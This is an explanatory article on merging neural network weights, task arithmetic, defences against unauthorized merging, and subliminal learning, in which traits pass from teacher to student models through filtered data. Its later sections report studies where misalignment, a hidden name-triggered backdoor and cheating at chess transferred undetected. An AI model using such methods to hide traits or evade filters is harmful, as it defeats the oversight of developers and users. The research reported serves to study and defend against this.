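The program picks a random λ between 0 and 1 at each step to lower the loss along the whole line. It learns the rotations and the changes inside heads, but keeps the order of units and heads that weight matching found. The barriers below were measured on ImageNet for ViT-L, a large image classifier, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the language models.

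| Pair | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching | Dual learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | – | 1.53 |

For Pythia-1B, the midpoint between the two models had a perplexity of about 1,760 before alignment and 22 afterwards, compared with about 18 for each original model. For ViT-L, accuracy with alignment stayed above 69% along the whole line between the two models, which scored 86% and 83% themselves, but it fell to roughly chance without alignment.

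OLMo-7B did much worse. Its midpoint perplexity was 52, far lower than with plain averaging but nearly five times that of the original models. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the barrier for Pythia-6.9B was only 0.18. The paper suggests that training data, initialization and the course of training may all matter, but it doesn't separate their effects.

The Pythia pairs may also be unusually easy to align. One model in each pair was trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, and the paper does not report whether the two started from the same random weights. They are unrelated only in that they share no pretrained checkpoint. A harder test used a 1.8-billion-weight pair trained on two different text collections, where the barrier fell from 7.50 to 0.55.

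### Does alignment find a correspondence or build one?

Learned matching trains on the same quantity that researchers use to judge it, and it has many free parameters. The rotation of Pythia-1B's residual stream alone has about 2.1 million angles. A low barrier could therefore mean either that the models already had corresponding parts or that training created a way to combine them.

Theus and colleagues have good evidence that, in small models, a correspondence exists before learned matching begins. Learned matching barely changed the pairing of units and heads that weight matching had found, and it mostly adjusted the rotation by angles of less than 45 degrees. Image transformers that started from the weight-matching solution reached a zero barrier within two passes through the data, whereas those that started without it still had a barrier after fifteen. Since weight matching uses neither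 the data nor the loss, much of the correspondence must already have been in the weights. This argument is weaker for the larger models, where weight matching by itself left the barrier almost unchanged and raised it slightly for Pythia-1B.

The Pythia results also suggest that the alignment added something new, beyond lining up the models' existing parts. After alignment, a nine-to-one blend of the two 1B models had a perplexity of 13.0 on WikiText, well below the 17.7 and 17.6 of the models themselves. Lining up existing parts might make a blend as good as the originals, or even a little better. A gain this large more likely came from the alignment also adapting the blends to WikiText-like text, since it had trained on WikiText for 50,000 steps.

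Alignment helped far less on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, an original 1B model scored 84%, the aligned blend 64% and the unaligned blend 36%. On a set of easier school science questions, the scores were 57%, 37% and 29%. Alignment recovered some ability, but the aligned blend still scored well below the original on both sets, even though its barrier on encyclopedia text was only 0.23. None of these tests measured refusal.

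A high barrier after matching is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a better match. The June 2026 paper proves that transforming both models offers no more freedom than transforming one, since any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single one. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier for Pythia-1B from 0.28 to 0.23, with the other settings the same, so the improvement must come from an easier search. A better search might therefore also lower OLMo's barrier of 1.53.

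A third model gives a stricter test. If models share a common structure, then aligning A with B and B with C should also align A with C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the conjecture, in which the right reordering can depend on the pair, from a strong form, in which one reordering of each network works with all the others. Theus and colleagues cite *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) as finding that weight matching carries over to a third model better than methods trained on the loss, which may overfit to the pair. Reusing one safety edit across many unrelated models would require the strong form to hold.

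### Making a model deliberately unmergeable

The same symmetries let a developer make a model difficult to merge without changing what it does. A company might release a fine-tuned model but want to stop others from merging it with their own. *Disrupting Model Merging* (2025) introduced a defence called PaRaMS, which reorders the feed-forward units and rescales weights inside the attention heads. This moves the model to a distant point in weight space where it computes the same function.

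In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger version, MergeLock, which applies random invertible matrices inside each head. They tested both defences on eight versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for a different image task, merging two at a time by adding their task vectors to the original model. The table gives average accuracy when they merged the scene-recognition model with each of the other seven.

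| Scene-recognition model | Accuracy after merging | After an attempt at alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 78.1% | – |
| PaRaMS | 5.9% | 77.8% |
| MergeLock | 3.8% | 5.4% |

Merging these protected models with their partners fails, even though they descend from the same checkpoint and give the same outputs as they did before protection. Common ancestry and unchanged outputs are therefore not enough for two models to fit together. Their weights must also use the same coordinates, meaning the same order of units and the same directions for features.

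A locked model would be incompatible with helpful edits as well as unwanted ones. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could weaken a model's safety by merging a harmful model into it, and a lock would hinder this. But a safety vector calculated from unlocked relatives would also change the wrong weights, just as the edit to A did in B. The developer can avoid this by giving trusted users the transformation matrices, which work as a key.

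MergeLock appeared strong when Wang and colleagues tried to align the protected model with another fine-tuned model. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) aligned it with the public pretrained checkpoint instead. In a merge covering all eight tasks, MergeLock cut average accuracy from 67.2% to 5.1%, but this alignment restored it to 66.4%. PaRaMS did no better, and with a third defence, MergeBarrier, accuracy was still 60.8% after alignment.

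The lock is weak because fine-tuning changes a model so little. In the example that Guo and colleagues examined, the task vector was typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the pretrained weights. A locked model is therefore almost entirely a disguised copy of a public one, and comparing the two reveals most of the disguise. This kind of lock should be much harder to undo when the original checkpoint is secret, though the experiments did not cover that case.

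Newer defences change the model itself instead of only disguising it. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) reports that its method, MergeGuard, reduced accuracy after merging by an average of 52 percentage points, compared with 31 for PaRaMS, while the protected model stayed close to its original accuracy. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) builds the protection into fine-tuning, so it can also be used when a developer releases only a small add-on to a public model. The earlier defences cannot protect such add-ons because they have to rewrite the full set of weights.

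Guo and colleagues also propose a defence against their own attack. During fine-tuning, the defence pushes the attention weights away from the pretrained checkpoint, and it stopped the attack with little loss of accuracy. Because the weights have actually moved, the developer has no key that would undo the change and let the model use safety edits from related models again.

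## Why can fine-tuning changes be added and subtracted?

Models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint mostly keep the same coordinates, so engineers can store a task vector and reuse it separately from the model it came from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_0

Here θ_0 is the checkpoint from which fine-tuning started. An edit adds one or more task vectors to the checkpoint, each multiplied by a strength λ:

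θ_new = θ_0 + λ_1 × τ_1 + λ_2 × τ_2 + …

A positive strength adds what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative one subtracts it. Averaging two fine-tuned models is a special case of the formula, with a strength of ½ for each task vector.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Editing models with task arithmetic*. They found that adding several task vectors could improve one model on several tasks at once, and that subtracting a vector also changed the model's behavior as expected. They also found that if task A is to B as C is to D, adding τ_C + τ_B − τ_A can improve a model on D without training data from D.

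Their main benchmark used eight image tasks, such as recognizing cars and traffic signs and reading house numbers. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, repeated it with several sizes of CLIP. In the addition test, they added all eight task vectors to the pretrained model. In the subtraction test, they subtracted one task vector at a time and used ImageNet to check for damage to other abilities.

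| Average accuracy | CLIP ViT-B/32 (smaller) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, pretrained model | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| Eight tasks, after adding all eight vectors | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Subtracted task, after subtraction | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet, pretrained model | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, after subtraction | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Addition gave a single model much of the skill of eight specialists. The smaller model kept about 77% of the specialists' accuracy and the larger one about 89%. The loss on ImageNet was small because the researchers chose the strength of each subtraction so that the model kept at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy. The useful result is how far accuracy on the target task could fall within that limit. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) applies the same two tests to T5, a Google language model, as well as to CLIP.

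### Adding weight changes adds their effects

The simplest explanation comes from calculus. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x, and let J(x) be the derivative of that output with respect to the weights, measured at θ_0. J(x) gives the rate at which the output moves when each weight increases slightly. For a small change τ:

f(x; θ_0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + J(x)τ

Adding two task vectors then gives:

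f(x; θ_0 + τ_A + τ_B) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + J(x)τ_A + J(x)τ_B

In the first-order account of task arithmetic, the effects of fine-tuning on a model's output add up because the changes to its weights add up. Subtracting a weight change reverses its effect for the same reason.

The approximation leaves out how J changes as the weights move. The largest missing interaction between the two vectors is τ_Aᵀ H(x) τ_B, where H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast J changes. Halving both strengths halves each intended effect but cuts this interaction to a quarter, which helps explain why the best strengths in these experiments are usually below 1.

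A network with one hidden unit and no ReLU is a simple example. Its output is a × b × x, where the weights a and b both start at 1. Task vector A adds 0.1 to a, and task vector B adds 0.1 to b. When both are added, the first-order formula predicts an output of 1.2x, and the true output is 1.21x. If each vector adds 1 instead, the formula predicts 3x, but the true output is 4x.

The same example shows why a change made for one model can work in its relatives. Adding τ_B to a model that already contains τ_A gives exactly the same weights as adding both vectors to their common checkpoint, so the edit works as intended if the interaction between the vectors is small. In a relative whose first weight is 1.1, τ_B raises the output by 0.11x instead of 0.1x.

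An unrelated network with weights of −1 and −1 also returns x, but both derivatives have the opposite sign, so the same edit lowers the output to 0.9x.

### Small changes are not always linear

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. Yu, Yu and colleagues found in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) that most individual weights moved by less than 0.002 in 13-billion-weight language models fine-tuned from Llama 2. Continued pretraining quickly raised the changes to around 0.03. The first-order account becomes less reliable as changes grow.

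How small the fine-tuning changes must be depends on how quickly J changes, so their sizes alone cannot show whether fine-tuning is nearly linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this directly by taking ordinary task vectors for CLIP and calculating each output with the first-order formula instead of running the edited network. If fine-tuning were nearly linear, the two methods would give similar results.

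With all eight vectors added, the smaller model scored 57.1% under the first-order formula but 71.4% when the researchers ran the real network. The gap also appeared on single tasks, where the reported ratios imply averages of roughly 70% and 93%. Fine-tuning had changed CLIP in ways that the first derivative does not capture, and task addition benefited from those changes too. The first-order account gives a good reason to expect addition to work when changes are small enough, but it does not fully explain why it worked here.

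One advantage of the linear versions was that their tasks interfered less. They kept 82% of their single-task accuracy after addition, against 77%, and subtraction lowered accuracy on the target task to 14.8% instead of 24.0%. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore tried training the linear approximation directly, so that the task vectors would work better with it. Accuracy after addition rose to 76.5% for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, both better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

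Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that this kind of training lengthened one run on the larger CLIP model from 158 to 281 minutes and raised memory use by about 60%. The larger model also gained less from it than the smaller one, so the extra time and memory may be harder to justify at the scale of current language models.

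### Each vector must leave other inputs alone

Even if the first-order formula were exact, task addition could still fail. Suppose that, for a photograph of a car, the car vector raises the correct label's score by 3 and a vector trained on handwritten digits raises a wrong label's score by 4. The effects add exactly as predicted, but the merged model may still misidentify the car.

Addition therefore also needs what Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call weight disentanglement. Each task vector should change the model's outputs on its own task's inputs and nowhere else. If the tasks have separate sets of inputs, the condition is:

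- for an input from task A, the model with all the vectors gives the same output as the model with only A's vector;
- for an input from none of the tasks, it gives the same output as the original checkpoint.

In the first-order account, the first condition requires J(x)τ_B to be zero for every input x from task A. But weight disentanglement does not require linearity. A task vector can have a nonlinear effect on inputs from its own task as long as it does not change the model's outputs on inputs from the other tasks. Weight disentanglement also does not guarantee a good model, since two poorly trained task vectors can have no effect on each other's tasks.

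Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured departures from this ideal by adding two task vectors to a model at various strengths and counting how often its predictions differed from those of a model with only the relevant vector. For CLIP, disagreements were rare near the pretrained checkpoint and common at strengths above 1. The researchers also examined the patterns of output change that the linear version of CLIP uses to learn a set of aerial photographs. These patterns were much stronger on aerial photographs than on pictures of cars, as the theory predicts.

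Image tasks suit this definition because a photograph of a car is not also a handwritten digit. Language model tasks overlap much more. A request for code that breaks into a computer belongs to both programming and refusal, so a coding vector and a safety vector should both affect the answer, and the definition does not specify which should prevail.

### Sharing random weights is not enough

If weight disentanglement were a general property of neural networks, task addition should also work for networks that start from the same random weights. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by repeating the addition test with randomly initialized vision transformers of the same designs. They trained a separate network on each of the eight tasks, then added the eight resulting vectors to the shared random weights.

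| Network and training method | Average accuracy on its own task | Accuracy after adding all eight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary training | 48.5% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/32, linear approximation | 27.8% | 3.8% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary training | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| ViT-L/14, linear approximation | 24.8% | 6.1% |

The untrained networks scored about 5%, so adding the vectors erased nearly everything the separate networks had learned. The comparison with pretrained models is not entirely fair, because the networks trained from random weights were weaker even on single tasks, where the smaller design reached 48.5%, compared with about 93% after pretraining. Their weights may also have moved much farther during training, which would make interactions between the vectors stronger.

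Distance cannot explain the failure in the linear rows. A linear approximation keeps J fixed, so the effects of the task vectors add up exactly at any distance, and the interaction from the two-weight example cannot occur. Addition still failed, so each vector must have changed the outputs on other tasks' images.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that weight disentanglement develops during pretraining. If so, a shared pretrained checkpoint makes task vectors reusable by giving the models a common set of coordinates and by organizing the weights so that learning one task has little effect on others. Shared random weights provide only the common coordinates, which training may not preserve.

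### Does pretraining give each task its own features?

To explain how pretraining produces weight disentanglement, Liu and colleagues propose that a pretrained model uses different internal features for different tasks, a property they call task-feature specialization. They define a feature as what one column of a weight matrix computes. A task uses a feature if changing the feature's activity changes the model's output on that task's inputs. Specialization is perfect when no two tasks use the same feature.

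Their proof that this prevents interference assumes that the first-order account holds, and then considers each feature in turn. To see how vector B could disturb task A, multiply B's change to a feature by task A's sensitivity to that feature, and add up the results over all the features:

1. If task B uses the feature, task A does not, so A's outputs are insensitive to the change.
2. If task B does not use the feature, training on B has no reason to change it, so B's change is close to zero.

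Every product is therefore close to zero, and so is the total interference. The argument is sound, but it relies on strong assumptions. The test of the first-order formula had already shown that fine-tuning CLIP is not close to linear. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect specialization is rare in practice, since different tasks often rely on the same features.

The theory predicts that weight columns serving different tasks should be orthogonal (at right angles to each other), which researchers can check. The derivation also assumes that the inputs to each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Normalization layers control the overall scale of activity, but they don't generally remove correlations between units.

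Liu and colleagues measured the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP model and found a sharp peak at 90 degrees. This is weak evidence by itself, because long random vectors are also nearly orthogonal. The angle between two random vectors with 768 entries, the width of this model's residual stream, is usually within about four degrees of 90. Untrained networks should therefore show a similar peak, yet task addition failed when training started from random weights. Liu and colleagues treat orthogonality as a clue to specialization only in well-trained models, and they do not present it as the cause of disentanglement.

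Their practical method, OrthoReg, does not rely on the pretrained model being specialized. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change ΔW towards right angles and a fixed length:

penalty = ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

I is the identity matrix, and the double bars mean the sum of the squares of the entries. The penalty applies within each task, but Liu and colleagues argue that it also makes the vectors of different tasks more nearly orthogonal, and their measurements support this. With the penalty, accuracy after addition rose from 70.3% to 73.4% for the smaller CLIP model and from 84.1% to 88.2% for the larger one. Subtraction also removed more of the target task.

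Part of the improvement in the larger merged model's accuracy relative to its specialists came from weaker specialists. With the penalty, the merged model reached 100.1% of their accuracy, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a near-total absence of interference. But the reported figures imply that those specialists averaged about 88%, compared with about 94% for specialists trained without the penalty. The merged model itself did improve, so the method is useful, but the result does not establish that pretraining had given each task its own features.

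### Averaging, TIES and DARE

Task vectors often conflict in practice, so engineers have developed rules for combining them. Suppose that two vectors change three weights by these amounts:

A = (0.8, −0.2, 0.1)

B = (−0.1, 0.5, 0.1)

Their average is (0.35, 0.15, 0.1). It shrinks A's largest change from 0.8 to 0.35, mostly because averaging divides by two. Their sum is (0.7, 0.3, 0.2), which keeps more of the large changes but also doubles the change on which the vectors agree.

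Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a rule with three steps:

1. Trim each vector by keeping its largest changes, typically the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the nonzero changes that have this sign.

Without trimming, TIES gives (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) in the example. For the first weight, the positive change is larger in magnitude than the negative one, so TIES discards −0.1 and keeps 0.8. The merged change can then be multiplied by a strength λ, as in ordinary task addition.

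Trimming is possible because much of a task vector has little effect. Across eleven tasks, keeping the largest 20% of the changes gave about the same performance as keeping them all. Signs matter much more for large changes than for small ones. Randomly reversing the signs of the largest 20% or 30% steadily reduced performance, while reversing the others had little effect.

The table compares the rules for a larger T5 fine-tuned on seven language tasks and the larger CLIP model on the usual eight image tasks. Yadav and colleagues tuned the strengths for addition and TIES on separate validation data.

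| Method | T5-Large | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 88.8% | 94.2% |
| One model trained on all the tasks | 88.1% | 93.5% |
| Averaging | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Task addition | 73.3% | 84.5% |
| TIES | 76.9% | 86.0% |

TIES was the best of the three merging rules but performed well below joint training, especially for T5. Every method got worse as the number of tasks grew. With fixed settings instead of tuned ones, TIES scored 69.7% on a smaller T5 model, compared with 73.2% for task addition.

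Another experiment suggests that choosing the wrong signs causes much of the remaining loss in performance. Yadav and colleagues used TIES to merge small add-ons to a language model, trained separately on eleven tasks, and the result scored 66.4%. When they took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the score rose to 72.0%, close to that model's own 73.1%. Merging is meant to avoid joint training, so this isn't a practical solution, but it shows how much merging could gain from a better way of choosing signs.

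DARE, which Yu and colleagues introduced, prepares task vectors for merging by removing changes at random. It sets each change to zero with probability *p* and divides the survivors by 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.5, vector A might become (1.6, 0, 0.2). The expected value of each change stays the same:

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × δ / (1 − *p*) = δ

A layer adds up contributions from many weights, so the random errors partly cancel. After DARE removed 90% of the changes from a mathematics model with seven billion weights, the activity in each layer still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. Without the rescaling, similarity fell to about 0.68. Larger models could lose more of their changes, and one with 70 billion weights still worked well after losing 99%.

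DARE works on a model's changes from an earlier checkpoint, and that checkpoint must be close enough to the model for the changes to be small. WizardCoder is a coding model fine-tuned from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens. WizardCoder's parameters usually differed from Code Llama's by no more than 0.0002, but they often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues measured the changes from Llama 2 and removed only 10% of them, WizardCoder's score on a programming test fell from 63% to zero.

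DARE thins out a single task vector more reliably than it improves merging. Yu and colleagues merged a chat model and a mathematics model, both fine-tuned from the same Llama 2 checkpoint. Plain task addition scored 66.3% on school mathematics, slightly above the mathematics model's 64.2%, and adding DARE made almost no difference. TIES scored only 15.8% on its own and 36.2% with DARE. Yu and colleagues suggest that the trimming in TIES can remove small but necessary changes, so a rule that works well for one set of models can seriously damage another.

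None of these rules makes the vectors equally influential. Suppose B becomes ten times as large, (−1, 5, 1), while A stays the same.

| Rule | A with the original B | A with B ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.35, 0.15, 0.1) | (−0.1, 2.4, 0.55) |
| Sum | (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) | (−0.2, 4.8, 1.1) |
| TIES without trimming | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | (−1, 5, 0.55) |

Under all three rules, the first weight now moves in B's direction, even though this was A's largest change. With averaging and addition, A's change still reduces B's effect a little. TIES discards A's change entirely wherever the signs conflict, and it could remove a small change that teaches refusal in the same way. Trimming partly protects the smaller vector because it keeps the top 20% of each vector's changes, so A's remaining changes survive wherever B's have been set to zero. But they are still small compared with B's.

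DARE doesn't correct the imbalance either, because it preserves the expected size of each vector. It can even make matters worse by adding random error to each change. The typical error is the change's size multiplied by √(*p* / (1 − *p*)), or three times its size when *p* is 0.9. For the first weight in the example, the typical error from the enlarged B would be 3, nearly four times A's whole change.

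An engineer can scale each task vector separately, for instance to give them all the same length. This prevents one vector from dominating only because it is larger. But vectors of equal length may still affect the merged model's behavior very differently, because most of the changes in a task vector can be unimportant, as the trimming experiments showed.

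## Can one model pass on traits through unrelated data?

An engineer needs access to a model's weights to add a task vector to it, but in subliminal learning a trait passes from teacher to student through training data alone. This matters for distillation because developers often filter the teacher's outputs first, assuming that a student cannot learn a bad habit from examples that never show it.

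Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested that assumption as follows:

1. Give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through an instruction or through fine-tuning. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher produce data on something else, such as number sequences, computer code or worked solutions to mathematics problems.
3. Remove anything that refers to the trait. For number sequences, this meant keeping only answers in a strict format.
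4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data. This model is the student.
5. Ask the student questions that could reveal the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

The experiment had two controls: the original model, and a student trained on numbers that the original model wrote without any instruction about animals. Students of animal-loving teachers named the teacher's favorite animal much more often than either control did. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students of owl-loving teachers named owls in over 60% of answers, against a baseline of about 12%.

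Harmful traits also transferred. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues kept only its correct, harmless-looking mathematics solutions, but a student trained on them still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The researchers also searched the filtered data for traces of the traits by reading examples and by asking language models to find them, but neither method detected them reliably.

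Whether preferences transferred depended on the student model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed the preferences of another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not those of Qwen2.5. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, and Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Outsiders cannot check this because the weights are secret.

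### The first training step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher. The proof holds whether those starting weights are random or come from a pretrained checkpoint.

The argument is short when the loss is a squared error. Let the student's weights be θ_0 and the teacher's be θ_0 + Δ, where Δ is the weight change that gave the teacher its trait. For an input x, the student's loss is:

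L(θ) = ½ × ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_0 + Δ)‖²

If J is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ_0, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by:

step = η × JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η × ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η × ‖JΔ‖²

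A squared length is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher for any input. The inner product is zero only if Δ has no first-order effect on the output for that input. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some other loss, Δ points in the direction that reduces that loss fastest. The student's step then also reduces that loss, although the student never trains on the trait.

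The guarantee does not hold when the starting weights differ. In the network from the discussion of task arithmetic, the output is a × b × x and both weights start at 1. If the teacher adds 0.1 to a, it returns 1.1x. A student that starts from the same weights learns to match this by raising both a and b, so its first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's. A student with weights of −1 and −1 also returns x at first, but it has to lower both weights to match the teacher. If a second output, a × x, represented the trait, training would raise it in the related student and lower it in the unrelated one.

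Transfer between unrelated models could still be possible, because a shared start is a sufficient condition in the theorem and the proof doesn't show that it is necessary. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the best-known version of the owl experiment. The teacher in that version got its preference from an instruction and had the same weights as the student, so Δ was zero.

### What happens over many steps

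Real training takes thousands of steps. If the first-order formula were exact, later small steps would keep the student's total movement pointing towards the teacher. But J changes as the weights move, and the student may come to match the teacher's outputs through weight changes largely unrelated to Δ.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the whole process in a small network, using a design from Cloud and colleagues. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never trained on digit images or labels.

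Across 100 runs, the student nevertheless recognized 55% of digits on average, when guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of training steps, the change that helped it match the extra outputs also helped it recognize digits. The overlap between the two was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but its effect accumulated over training. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still matched the extra outputs just as well.

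The drawback of using this as a defence is that calculating the component to remove requires examples of the trait. They also tried holding the student close to its original outputs early in training, which needs no such examples. This slowed the transfer, but the final accuracy was still 49%.

Shared random weights were enough here, but this is a tiny network on an easy task, the same kind of setting in which Frankle and colleagues found them to be enough for averaging. Even in this setting, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that the starting weights need not closely match. In their account, the important condition is that the teacher and student have compatible output layers. This fits the design, because the digit outputs and the extra outputs affect each other only through the layers they share (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). If both networks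 turn internal features into outputs in the same way, matching the extra outputs pushes the student's features towards the teacher's, and the digit outputs can then use them.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Language models are harder to analyse, and researchers have looked for the mechanism in different places. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) traces most of the effect to a few "divergence tokens" in the training data, the rare points where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer, and small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually did too. The student's early layers mattered most, and fine-tuning just one of them could be enough to transfer the trait.

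In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They also found that training gives the student a similar vector. When they cancelled the teacher's vector while it was writing the numbers used to train the student, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Cancelling the corresponding vector in a trained student removed over half of its preference.

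This could explain why the effect depends on the model. A "cat" vector makes a model talk about cats and also shifts its choice of numbers through accidental connections in its weights. Filtering removes mentions of cats but leaves the shifted numbers, which are linked to cats only in a model with the same accidental connections. Consistent with this, steering Qwen2.5 with its own vectors made it better at predicting its biased number sequences, while steering OLMo 3 with the corresponding vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's sequences.

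Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, provide more direct evidence for accidental connections. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations, such as a link between cats and the number nine, carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

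But Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about steering vectors. In Hadley and Gultepe's experiments, a student learned the teacher's vector when the teacher's preference came from a vector, but not when it came from an instruction. Some of the conflict may arise because Blank and colleagues compared the student with the shift that the instruction itself produced, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used a vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats". That cannot be the whole explanation, since Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on the instructed teacher's numbers, and this failed too.

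Tang and colleagues found a simpler signal in small models that had no chat training. They counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. In earlier experiments on chat models, shuffling a teacher's numbers removed most of the effect. The signal probably takes different forms in different models.

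### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait, and an instruction can produce it just as well. Nature Asia reported that Cloud and colleagues acknowledged this simplicity as a limitation when their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026) tested more complex traits, using the same Qwen model as teacher and student in each experiment.

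| Trait | Data the student trained on | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27% correct | 60% correct | 95% correct |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | – | 24% of such prompts | – |
| Cheating at chess against a computer | Number sequences | 11% of games | 58% of games | 100% of games |

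In the French experiment, the student answered in French on 20% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had not trained on, and never when the prompt contained a man's name. It had therefore learned the hidden trigger, or backdoor, as well as the behaviour, although its training data contained neither names nor French. In the chess experiment, students trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher cheated in at most 7% of games, so training on numbers was not itself the cause of the cheating.

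The hardest test used a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining. Dubiński and colleagues created a small network with random weights and used 50,000 examples to teach the teacher to predict the network's four outputs from its four inputs. The student then trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday instructions. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. This worked only when the student's training data included the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose learned to answer with four whole numbers, but its predictions were useless.

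These results also suggest that a single steering vector does not fully account for what the student learned. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the prediction task, and it matched the student on familiar kinds of input, explaining 39% of the variation. On inputs outside the training range, it explained only 11%, compared with 29% for the student.

Training settings can determine whether a trait passes at all. Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how many independent directions each weight matrix can change in. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, show that the effect does not depend on LoRA, contrary to the argument in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). With about 26,000 number sequences from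 a cat-loving teacher, a student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time after training with a rank-1 add-on and 3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights. With 500,000 sequences, ordinary fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting a student favours simple changes, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the data. Whatever the reason, a dataset that looks safe in one test may pass on a trait when used with different settings. A failed transfer between two models is also weak evidence unless the researchers tried many settings.

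### Random weights, data order and pretrained checkpoints

Tang and colleagues trained tens of thousands of student models in many settings. All the Pythia models in the comparison learned from the same text collection, in the same or a different order. The OLMo models learned from three different collections.

A run again counts as successful if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did. The control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The last column shows the median gain among successful runs only.

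| What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| The same pretrained checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| The same pretrained checkpoint | 86% | 9.6 |
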